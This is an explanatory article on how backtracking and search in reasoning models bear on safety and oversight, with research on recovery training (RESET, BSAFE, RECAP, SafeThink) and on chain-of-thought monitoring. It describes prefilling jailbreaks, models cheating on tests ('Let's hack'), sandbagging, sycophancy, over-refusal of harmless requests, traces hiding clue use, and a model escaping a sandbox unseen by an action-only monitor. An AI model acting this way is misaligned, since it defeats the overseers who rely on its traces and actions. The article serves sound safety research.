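# Backtracking and search in reasoning models: do they make AI systems safer and easier to oversee?

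## What backtracking and search are, and who can read them

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out extended working before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In it, models often drop one approach and try another. Backtracking means giving up a step already taken and resuming from an earlier point. Search is the wider activity of trying several possible continuations, judging them and keeping some. A branch is one line of steps that a search follows. The scorer is whatever judges the continuations, which can be a test, a trained reward model, or sometimes the same language model that wrote the steps.

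Backtracking and search both matter for safety. A model that can backtrack may undo a mistake before it does harm. A monitor (a person or second model that reads traces or actions to find misbehavior) may also learn from the ideas a model tried and rejected. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on either benefit.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made reasoning models famous, but the company kept its traces private. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone could read. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) annotated 400 of these traces in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and found a regular pattern. The model restates the problem, reaches an interim answer, and then reconsiders it one or more times, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before settling on a final answer.

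### One puzzle, worked through

Take the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8. Using each exactly once, and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, make 24. The pupil who solved it for NRICH's *3388*, a puzzle page for schools, checked every combination with the help of a spreadsheet. Many others bent the rules, with square roots, factorials or arithmetic in base nine. An invented but typical trace might run:

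> I need to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. 8 × 3 = 24, but that leaves a 3 and an 8, and I have to use those too. 24 + 8 − 3 = 29. 24 × 3 ÷ 8 = 9. Wait, this start doesn't work. I'll go back to the four numbers. I could try a factorial or a fraction. 3! × 8 − 3 × 8 = 24, but factorials aren't allowed. I'll try the fraction 8/3, which leaves a 3 and an 8. Then 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, and 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24. That uses two 3s, two 8s and only allowed operations, so the answer is 8/(3 − 8/3).

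Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, give a formal description of what happens in the middle of such a trace. A task has a set of states and a set of moves between them, and a straight solution is a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in a goal. Backtracking adds a move from a state sᵢ to a state sⱼ, where j is smaller than i. For puzzles of this kind, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) defines a state as the operations so far together with the numbers that remain. Listing only the numbers, and leaving out the factorial, the trace above goes like this:

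- s₀: 3, 3, 8, 8
- s₁: 24, 3, 8 (after 8 × 3)
- back to s₀: 3, 3, 8, 8
- s′₁: 8/3, 3, 8
- s′₂: 1/3, 8
- s′₃: 24

Backtracking has two parts, which Cai and colleagues keep separate: finding out that a partial solution is a dead end, and restoring an earlier state from which to make a different move. If a trace contains only the first part, that is only checking. Likewise, under the instructions for labeling traces in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a step counts as backtracking only if it reverses course. In the puzzle, "that leaves a 3 and an 8" and the last line are checks, while "Back to the four numbers" is the backtrack.

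Checks are very common. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the steps of 1,260 traces and counted an average of 19.1 checks per trace on intermediate steps, against 6.1 on a finished answer. The word "Wait" does not reliably show which checks change the result. In one trace printed by Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 worked out how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs two of blue and half that much white. It reached the right total of three almost at once, then wrote "Wait", "hold on" and "Alternatively" in turn, and came back to three every time.

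Branching is different again because it doesn't require an error. When the trace lists a factorial and a fraction as two things to try, neither has failed yet. If the model then rejects the factorial, it rules out one option without having to retract an earlier conclusion.

### Why training for right answers favors revision

In the usual form of this training, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Cai and colleagues, for example, gave 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. An attempt that starts with 8 × 3 can earn the 0.9 points only if it goes back. Backtracking is therefore more common among the rewarded attempts, even though it earns no points itself.

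Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. A straight run succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose the model notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those steps once. The chance of getting through a step rises to

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

and 0.988²⁰ is about 79%. A modest ability to notice and redo more than doubles the success rate.

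The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a single uncorrected error ruins the answer, that the model never redoes a correct step, and that a retry is as reliable as a first attempt. The last assumption is the most optimistic, since a model that misread a problem once may well misread it again. If retries work only half the time, overall success drops to about 54%. If retries are as reliable as first attempts but the model also redoes one correct step in five, overall success is about 65%.

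Real traces are better than these assumptions in one respect and worse in another. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces never fed into the final answer, often because they belonged to a line of reasoning the model had abandoned, so an error is less likely to make the answer wrong than these assumptions imply. But their automatic judge also rated as correct 64% of the steps that models later contradicted, compared with 84% of the replacements. Some of the contradicted steps may have followed validly from a bad premise and needed replacing anyway, but models still seem to abandon sound steps fairly often.

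Reward can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the same training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle like 24 but with a variable target. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, which already checked its work and backtracked, reached about 60% accuracy. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either, reached about 30%. Llama caught up when the researchers trained it beforehand on worked examples that contained backtracking. Examples with the same habits but wrong final answers helped just as much, while examples padded to the same length with placeholder text did not help, so the extra length alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

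DeepSeek's own training showed the same pattern. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during the reinforcement learning of an early version of the model. The count is a rough measure of reflection, because the list also included "but" and "however" and the responses were growing longer anyway.

More backtracking does not always improve results. Cai and colleagues varied the number of backtracks in the examples that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model studied before reinforcement learning. The model later scored 38.9% on Countdown when the examples had no backtracks, 69.7% when they had one, and 32.4% when they had three. On an easier pattern puzzle, examples without backtracks worked best. Backtracking seems to help when a first attempt is likely to fail, and to hurt otherwise.

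This kind of training doesn't obviously encourage branching either. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems that call for the best explanation of some evidence, and had a language model score the traces of one of them. When that model was rewarded only for correct answers, its average backtracking score rose from 0.69 to 0.93, but its score for exploring distinct explanations fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16. Training can therefore increase backtracking without increasing the exploration of alternatives, which an overseer needs to see to learn what the model considered.

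### Three places where search happens

In the trace above, the model proposes steps, judges them and backtracks by writing one continuous text, and it never erases anything. After it writes "Back to the four numbers", it continues as if it were back at s₀, but the failed 8 × 3 is still part of the text from which it produces its next words.

Search can also run in an outside program that calls a model many times. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and describes them as search over partial reasoning states. Some systems score each intermediate step, some score only finished solutions (by running code, say, or by majority vote), and some use the language model itself to do the scoring.

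*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential example, used the same 24 puzzle. In each of three rounds, a program prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 for possible next operations, prompted it again to rate each resulting set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five. The program solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote a single chain of steps. About 60% of those single chains had already failed after the first operation, as a chain that starts with 8 × 3 does.

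Given 3, 3, 8, 8, such a program might collect both 8 × 3 (leaving 24, 3, 8) and 8 ÷ 3 (leaving 2.67, 3, 8) in its first round. If the scorer ranks the fraction sixth, the program can no longer reach the solution, because this version only moves forward from the states it kept. Yao and colleagues also describe a version that follows one promising branch at a time and returns to the previous state when the scorer rates the branch hopeless. This version literally goes back, since the program can restore the old state and leave the failed text out of the next prompt. Tree-search agents apply the same design to actions, such as clicks on a website.

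Newer programs do better on the puzzle. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026), which reuses lessons from earlier puzzles, reports 85.3% accuracy with 11 model calls per puzzle. The plain tree search it builds on needed 51.7 calls. That search produces about fifty pieces of model output to find one line of arithmetic, and the user never sees most of them.

The last place search can happen is inside the model. A language model computes each word from long lists of numbers, called activations, and it can compare possible continuations there before writing anything. Asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a model might print 8/(3 − 8/3) straight away. A reader can't tell from that output whether the model weighed options internally or memorized the answer, which is on the web. Gandhi and colleagues saw part of a written search disappear from the text during training. Their Qwen model at first wrote out its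 verdicts, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high. Later it listed candidates and stopped at the right one without writing any evaluation. Latent reasoning takes this much further, because the model is designed to carry several steps of work in its internal vectors.

### What different readers get

Two people can therefore look at the same solved puzzle and have very different material in front of them.

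| What the reader receives | What it holds for 3, 3, 8, 8 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The 8 × 3 start, the return, the factorial, the fraction, the check | Anything the model computed but did not write |
| Summary | Perhaps: "tried several combinations and found one with a fraction" | Which combinations, and why each failed |
| Surviving branch | 8/3, then 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, then 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24 | Every dropped branch |
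| Answer alone | 8/(3 − 8/3) | All of the working |

Any of these readers can confirm that the answer is right, but only the reader of the full trace can count on learning that the model found a way to break the rules and rejected it. This hardly matters for a factorial. It matters more if the task is to repair a program and the model rejected the idea of deleting the test that kept failing.

Most customers of the leading companies are not in the top row. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the thinking text they receive is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that a setting can withhold the summary too. The response includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can send back in later turns but cannot read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, uses the term "reasoning tokens" for the model's working (tokens are the fragments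 of text that a model reads and writes).

Researchers face the same limit. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) held a board-game tournament among 27 models and tried to reconstruct from the traces which moves each model had considered. They succeeded for only 14 models. The proprietary models returned summaries that omitted the intermediate steps.

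### Four views and four questions

Some researchers hold that backtracking makes a model safer, because a model that can abandon a bad step can stop before taking a harmful one. Others argue that written search gives overseers evidence of what a model weighed and rejected. Skeptics answer that the model would have given the same answer without most of its written reversals. Others argue that revision and search can make failures worse, for instance by giving a model more chances to find an output that satisfies a faulty scorer.

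Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- When a model writes "Wait" and changes course, does anything change inside it?
- Do ideas that a model dropped, or never wrote down, still shape its answer?
- Can an overseer see the branches that a search agent tried and discarded?
- Will models go on doing their searching in text that people can read?

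## The view that backtracking makes a model safer

The case for this view starts from a weakness in ordinary safety training, which mostly affects the first few words of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings account for much of the model's safety. The researchers also tested the base version of the model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. When they made it begin each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

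A little probability shows why this is fragile. Call a harmful response h and its first token h₁. The chance that the model writes the whole response is

P(h) = P(h₁) × P(rest of h, given h₁)

Training can bring P(h) close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. If the first token appears anyway, little in the training discourages the rest. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the start of a harmful response and letting the model continue. The model produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when they wrote the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when they wrote the first forty.

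They trace the problem to the training data. People who write example responses almost never write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. Later training scores the model's own responses, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, little is left to penalize. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

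Supporters of backtracking argue that a model needs a way to recover after it starts a harmful response, and that recovery may be easier than prevention. Prevention requires the model to recognize danger in every possible request, including requests in rare languages or odd encodings, while recovery requires it to recognize harm in text it has already written. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives this some support. It found that a model's internal activations indicated harm more clearly as a harmful response went on. But the signal was clear only when the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there, so a model may hold the information without acting on it.

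Three things decide how much a way back is worth. Suppose a share b of responses starts badly, the model notices a share n of those, and a share s of the ones it notices ends safely. The share of unsafe responses is then

b × (1 − n × s)

If b is 10%, n is 80% and s is 90%, the formula gives 2.8%. Most objections to backtracking are doubts about n or s, or complaints about false alarms, which the formula leaves out.

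As a first remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful response. In half of the training draws, the response broke off after up to 100 tokens and turned into a refusal. When they again supplied five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful output fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. This model recovers, but it doesn't delete the harmful beginning, so the user still sees it.

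### Deleting a bad start

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a way to delete the failed attempt. They trained two small models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B, to write a special token, RESET, when a response had gone wrong and then start again. These were ordinary chat models with no separate reasoning trace, so the backtracking happened in the response itself.

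To build the training examples, the researchers used an existing dataset that pairs each prompt with a safe and an unsafe response. They cut each unsafe response at random points until a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged the part before the cut. The resulting openings were harmful enough to recognize but not long.

Training then had two stages. In the first, the model saw a prompt and an unsafe opening, and learned to continue with RESET and the safe response. This stage never trained the model to produce the opening, so it did not make the harmful text itself more likely. The second stage used direct preference optimization, a method that takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. There were two kinds of pair:

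- An unsafe opening followed by RESET and a safe response was better than the full unsafe response.
- A safe response was better than one that began safely, reset, and then turned unsafe.

The first kind of pair teaches the model to backtrack, and the second discourages it from doing so without cause. Llama reset in only 0.2% of the safety tests after the first stage of training alone, but in 49.9% after both that stage and the preference stage.

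When the trained model writes RESET, the unsafe opening stays in its context, where it can help the model write something safer. Once the response is complete, the serving software deletes everything up to and including RESET. The user sees only the second attempt, and an overseer can read the deleted text only if the provider keeps a copy.

On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama trained to backtrack gave unsafe responses 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version trained in the same two stages without backtracking. With backtracking, Gemma's rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The gap was wider when the researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt. Ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe response to 66% of the prompts, while the version that could backtrack did so for 16%.

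Results under attack were more mixed. When the testers supplied a compliant opening, as Qi and colleagues had, the attack success rate against Llama fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. When a program rewrote the prompts to resemble hand-made attempts to get around safety training, the rate fell only from 84% to 37%, even though Llama reset in 84.5% of those tests. At most 15.5% of the responses could have been unsafe without a reset, so at least 21.5% were unsafe despite one. The weak point in the formula was therefore s. Zhang and colleagues concluded that all their models were still far from adequately robust.

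Resetting also slows responses. Llama reset in about half of the safety tests, but the comparison model was unsafe in only about one in twenty, so many resets probably discarded acceptable text. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first usable word, and the system produced 12% less usable text per second. Making RESET slightly less likely removed most of the delay and kept a similar level of safety. Outside the safety tests, the models almost never reset, so ordinary users would hardly notice the difference.

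### Going back only as far as necessary

A full restart makes sense when the request itself is harmful, but less so when a model has written several pages of good code and one offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to return to any point in a response. The model writes a token that names the broken policy, copies out the offending passage, writes a second token and a replacement, and then continues. Because each policy has its own token, an operator can make one kind of correction more or less likely, for example to let a medical researcher ask questions that a general product would avoid answering.

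The researchers compared this with resetting on 100 responses that began helpfully and then turned harmful partway through. Gemma 2 9B continued the harm in 52% of cases with ordinary training, 45% with resetting and 9% with BSAFE. The test cases followed the same pattern as BSAFE's training data, which probably made BSAFE look more effective than it is. BSAFE also lowered the rate from 61.0% to 5.7% on an existing set of harmful requests with harmful openings.

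BSAFE left mathematics scores almost unchanged, but its first tests did not detect a decline in the quality of chat responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data won only 28.2% of chat comparisons against an ordinary model. They blamed generic, low-quality training examples. Their replacement examples take a good answer by the model itself and insert a harmful passage somewhere plausible. The original answer then shows where to return to and how to continue. With these examples, the model won 49.4% of the comparisons.

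The 2026 method also shortens the correction. The model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, and then continues. As with RESET, the unwanted words stay in the model's context, but a program holds back a small buffer of output and removes them before they reach the user. This works for text still in the buffer, but it would not help an agent that had already sent an email or deleted a file.

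After training on examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. A second language model acts as critic, finds any violations, and sets the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Removes a real violation and continues safely and usefully | +1.0 |
| Removes a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes harmless text | −0.5 |
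| Leaves a violation in place | −1.0 |

The −0.5 reward is meant to prevent the false alarms that RESET produced. But the two highest rewards are equal, so a model isn't penalized for writing something harmful if it corrects it well afterwards.

On harmful requests from real chat logs, models trained this way gave harmful responses 1–2% of the time, compared with 24–28% for ordinary versions. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in one trained model, its rate rose from 1% to 18%. The same model's rate was 24% with ordinary training and 22% with reinforcement learning that did not involve backtracking. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ability to backtrack, and without it the trained model was only a little less likely to write harmful text than the ordinary version.

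The method still worked with a less accurate critic. The main critic judged about 98% of 100 test cases correctly, and a weaker one judged 82% correctly. Models trained with the weaker critic still gave harmful responses only 2–4% of the time. But both critics used the same instructions, so neither can teach a model to catch a kind of harm that those instructions don't cover.

### Practicing recovery inside a reasoning trace

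Reasoning models can backtrack without any special token, but they often fail to do so when it matters for safety. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 words of reasoning from a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters and had larger models continue from there. The weak model and a 32-billion-parameter model both tended to follow the reasoning they were given. The larger model normally responded safely to 72.2% of harmful requests, but to only 35.1% when it continued from the weak model's reasoning. The weak model's rate of safe responses rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the larger model's reasoning.

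The researchers' remedy, RECAP, trains models to recover from such openings. A weakly safety-trained model supplies reasoning that leans toward helping with harmful requests, and an overcautious model supplies reasoning that leans toward refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model being trained has to continue from the supplied reasoning, and it gets a high reward only if it refuses the harmful requests and helps with the harmless ones. In one example, the user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and the supplied reasoning begins by calling the question unsafe.

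Each training step works as follows:

1. The software picks a request. For half of the safety-related requests, it also inserts up to 500 words of flawed reasoning.
2. The model writes 16 continuations, each with more reasoning and a final response.
3. Other models score the final responses, for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless.
4. The software compares each score with the average for the group, and an update makes the better continuations more likely. It adjusts only what the model wrote, never the inserted reasoning.

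The last step compares the continuations by scoring each one as (R − mean) ÷ standard deviation, where R is its reward. In a simplified case where rewards are 1 or 0 and 4 of the 16 continuations recover, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each recovery scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If none of the 16 recovers, the software discards the request. Like the training for right answers described earlier, this method can only strengthen recoveries that the model already makes occasionally.

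The training set held 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems never had flawed openings. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. "Plain reinforcement learning" refers to training on the same data without the flawed openings.

| Test (% safe, helpful or correct) | Original model | Plain reinforcement learning | RESET | RECAP |
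|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 84.4 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with a flawed opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 98.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 88.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 70.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 70.0 |

Plain reinforcement learning made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests, a common complaint about safety training. RECAP avoided the extra refusals (fourth row), presumably because the model had practiced backing out of needless refusals as well as harmful plans. The model's math performance did not drop either.

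RECAP beat RESET on every row, but the two also differed in training method. The RESET version learned from fixed examples and preference pairs, while RECAP used reinforcement learning, and even plain reinforcement learning beat RESET on ordinary harmful requests. Comparing RECAP with plain reinforcement learning is cleaner because only the flawed openings differ. Another experiment also points to the flawed openings as the cause. When the researchers inserted sound reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no insertions, apparently because it could earn its reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. But when every harmful request came with a flawed opening, the model did not learn to start well on its own.

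The RECAP model also stopped to reconsider in traces that nobody had tampered with. On disguised harmful requests, it did so in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% after plain reinforcement learning. When the researchers inserted a flawed opening, the first reconsideration came in the last quarter of what the model wrote in 12% of cases.

One result suggests that written backtracking only partly explains RECAP's safety gains. Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with flawed reasoning and made the model go straight to its final response. The RECAP model still responded safely 98.1% of the time, against 70.3% after plain reinforcement learning. It had no chance to backtrack in the trace, so it must also have become more likely to depart from its trace in the final response. That made it safer in this test, but it also makes the trace a poorer guide to what the model will do.

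RECAP did less well in another group's test. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with plain reinforcement learning on three models. On disguised harmful requests, the same Llama model scored 93.0% with RECAP and 87.8% with plain reinforcement learning, but Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with RECAP, at 80.2% against 82.8%. Peng and colleagues had seen a clear gain on a smaller Qwen3 model, so the difference may lie in the training setup. The explanation in *Self-ReSET* is that borrowed openings don't resemble the mistakes a stronger model makes by itself.

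Their alternative collects those mistakes during training. A guard model reads each trace as the model being trained writes it, and marks the first point where the reasoning turns unsafe. The software saves the trace up to that point, and the model later trains on recovering from there. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.1%.

Even this method often failed when the harm was hard to see. The researchers tested reasoning that gradually made a harmful request look acceptable. The Llama model responded safely in 10.5% of these cases after RECAP and in 37% after training on its own mistakes. A model can't back out of a mistake it doesn't recognize, and an overseer would most want help with the subtle cases.

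It is also hard to say how well these results extend to the strongest models. The largest model any of these groups trained to recover had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at noticing harm, but it might also write more persuasive reasons for going ahead.

### Prompting recovery from outside

If a model doesn't reliably notice when its reasoning becomes unsafe, a separate system can check for it. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeThink, which needs no further training of the reasoning model. A safety scorer rates each step of the trace. If the score falls below a threshold, the software rejects the step, adds the words "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again.

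The idea is that a model under attack can still reason safely but almost never does so unprompted. To check this, the researchers sampled up to 20 versions of the next step from each of three models and kept the safest. Even the safest of 20 stayed below the threshold. When they added the phrase, two samples could be enough to reach it.

They had chosen the phrase by testing several candidates. "Wait, think again" did not work, and the phrases that worked all mentioned safety. So for these models, being told to reconsider was not enough. Reconsidering doesn't necessarily make a response safer, because a model can also reason its way out of a refusal.

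The researchers tested SafeThink on six open models that take both images and text. Reasoning training had made some of these models much less safe. One set of attacks that used images succeeded 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision, compared with 19.1% against the model it was built from. SafeThink reduced R1-Onevision's rate to 5.7%. Across the models, accuracy on visual mathematics problems stayed almost the same, at 63.5%, and responses took a few tenths of a second longer on average.

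When the software could intervene only during the first one to three steps, attack success still fell sharply, and further intervention added little. The method therefore needs little extra computation. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the first steps set the plan and the later ones carry it out, which fits the finding that 200 borrowed words can change a whole response.

This probably doesn't hold for every kind of harm, though. In these tests, the harmful aim was already in the request. In the experiment by Sel and colleagues, blocking backtracking only in the middle of a response raised the rate of harmful output from 1% to 7%. To catch a long response that goes wrong on its third page, a scorer would have to still be evaluating it at that point.

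An outside scorer also makes mistakes. *SafeSpec* (2026) warns that safety scores for single steps are noisy, and that a system which refuses whenever a score dips will turn away harmless requests. SafeSpec therefore returns to an earlier step and tries another way forward. SafeThink similarly limits the effect of a false alarm to a few extra words and a second attempt at one step. However, mathematics problems rarely look dangerous, so steady results on them are little evidence of how often false alarms would make the model refuse harmless requests. A missed violation is more serious, because SafeThink acts only when the score falls, and the model must otherwise detect the problem without help.

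## The view that written search gives overseers evidence

SafeThink's scorer reads a trace to steer the model. Other researchers want monitors to read traces to learn what a model is trying to do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the case for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They give two reasons why a trace might reveal bad intentions. A model may be unable to do the task without writing its reasoning down, or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to.

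The first reason is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within one pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it.

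Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer performs one step. A model with 60 layers can then take 60 dependent steps before it writes anything. A task with 600 dependent steps needs ten passes, with at least nine written tokens to carry results between them. Nine tokens is very little text, and a person might not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues therefore add a second claim, that models learn from human writing and so by default use words with their ordinary meanings.

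Search uses this memory heavily. A model that has tried 8 × 3 and rejected it needs some record of the failure, or it may try 8 × 3 again. A model working out a harmful plan should also need such a record if the plan is complicated enough. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would require long planning, though they accept that some dangerous actions would not.

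The second reason is that models often write down more than they need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for stating a bad intention in its reasoning. This habit is less dependable than a model's need to write out its reasoning, because a model could lose the habit without losing any ability.

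Korbak and colleagues argue that traces can offer an early view of a model's goals even if it takes no harmful action. They say little about rejected plans in particular, but their argument would cover the earlier case of a model that thinks of deleting a failing test and decides against it.

### Measuring what a monitor can learn

OpenAI built a large set of tests to find out how well this works in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes the results, which Guan and colleagues at the company also published as a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's behavior. The property may be harmful, such as cheating, or harmless, such as using a certain theorem. The 13 evaluations are of three kinds:

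- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behavior changed.
- In process tests, experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, researchers measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

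OpenAI's team chose not to measure faithfulness, which is the extent to which a trace states the factors that produced the answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Conversely, a trace may contain all the relevant information in a form that the monitor can't interpret.

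The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that it leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives the formula:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing. One that flips a coin scores 0.25.

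Intervention tests must account for the hinted answers a model might have given anyway. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then caused at least 30 of every 50 hinted answers given with it, or 60%. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 45% of all those hinted answers, its true positive rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

When there are few samples, random variation can look like a real effect. Late in one training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Guan and colleagues later changed their method, using one part of the samples to choose problems and the rest to score them. Too few problems then qualified for a score in the later stages of training, and the team concluded that the fall had been noise.

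The tests covered several OpenAI models, including GPT-5 Thinking, o3 and o4-mini, and three models from other companies. Most of the leading models could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly. In almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than those that read only actions and final outputs.

Models also became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, as the necessity argument would predict. Longer traces presumably include more abandoned attempts, but OpenAI measured length rather than backtracking, so the result doesn't show that those attempts made the difference. In practice, developers could use a small model that reasons at length instead of a larger model that reasons briefly. The small model can come close to the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a "monitorability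 tax".

It also helped to ask models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed. This improved the monitor's predictions more than reading only the model's reply did. In the test for sycophancy, where a model bends its judgment to please the user, the monitors could detect very little of it.

OpenAI has since released most of the tests, and it reports results on them for its new reasoning models. Other developers can now run the tests, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare a new model with an open one of similar size.

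Recent results make it more important to compare a model's written search with its actions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one test, AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked only their actions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the test measures what the model can do more than what it is likely to do.

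### Incomplete traces can still be informative

Models often leave simple hints out of their traces, which seems to undermine the case for reading traces. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested whether models also leave out hints that take work to use. The researchers gave three models math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a hint about the answer. If a model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the hint.

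The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One was a fake software update that set the expected answer to the length of a line of placeholder text plus 4,002. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR also had the models decode each clue immediately, without writing a reasoning trace.

The models could almost never decode some clues when they had to answer immediately. METR examined 21,272 traces in which models used such clues. In only three traces, the model plausibly neither showed how it decoded the clue nor mentioned using one. This standard is looser than honesty, since a trace passed if it contained the main steps, even if the model claimed to have seen the calculation in a dream.

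METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases where it had not. The detection rate was still about 99% when the clue was so simple that the model did not need to write out any reasoning to use it. Models apparently write differently when they copy an answer than when they solve the problem, whether or not they mention the clue.

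Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing. They got models to conceal their use of easy clues, but the resulting traces looked so odd that o3 still caught them. One prompt had the model talk like a caveman and claim its answers came from trees and stars, but the model often wrote out the arithmetic anyway.

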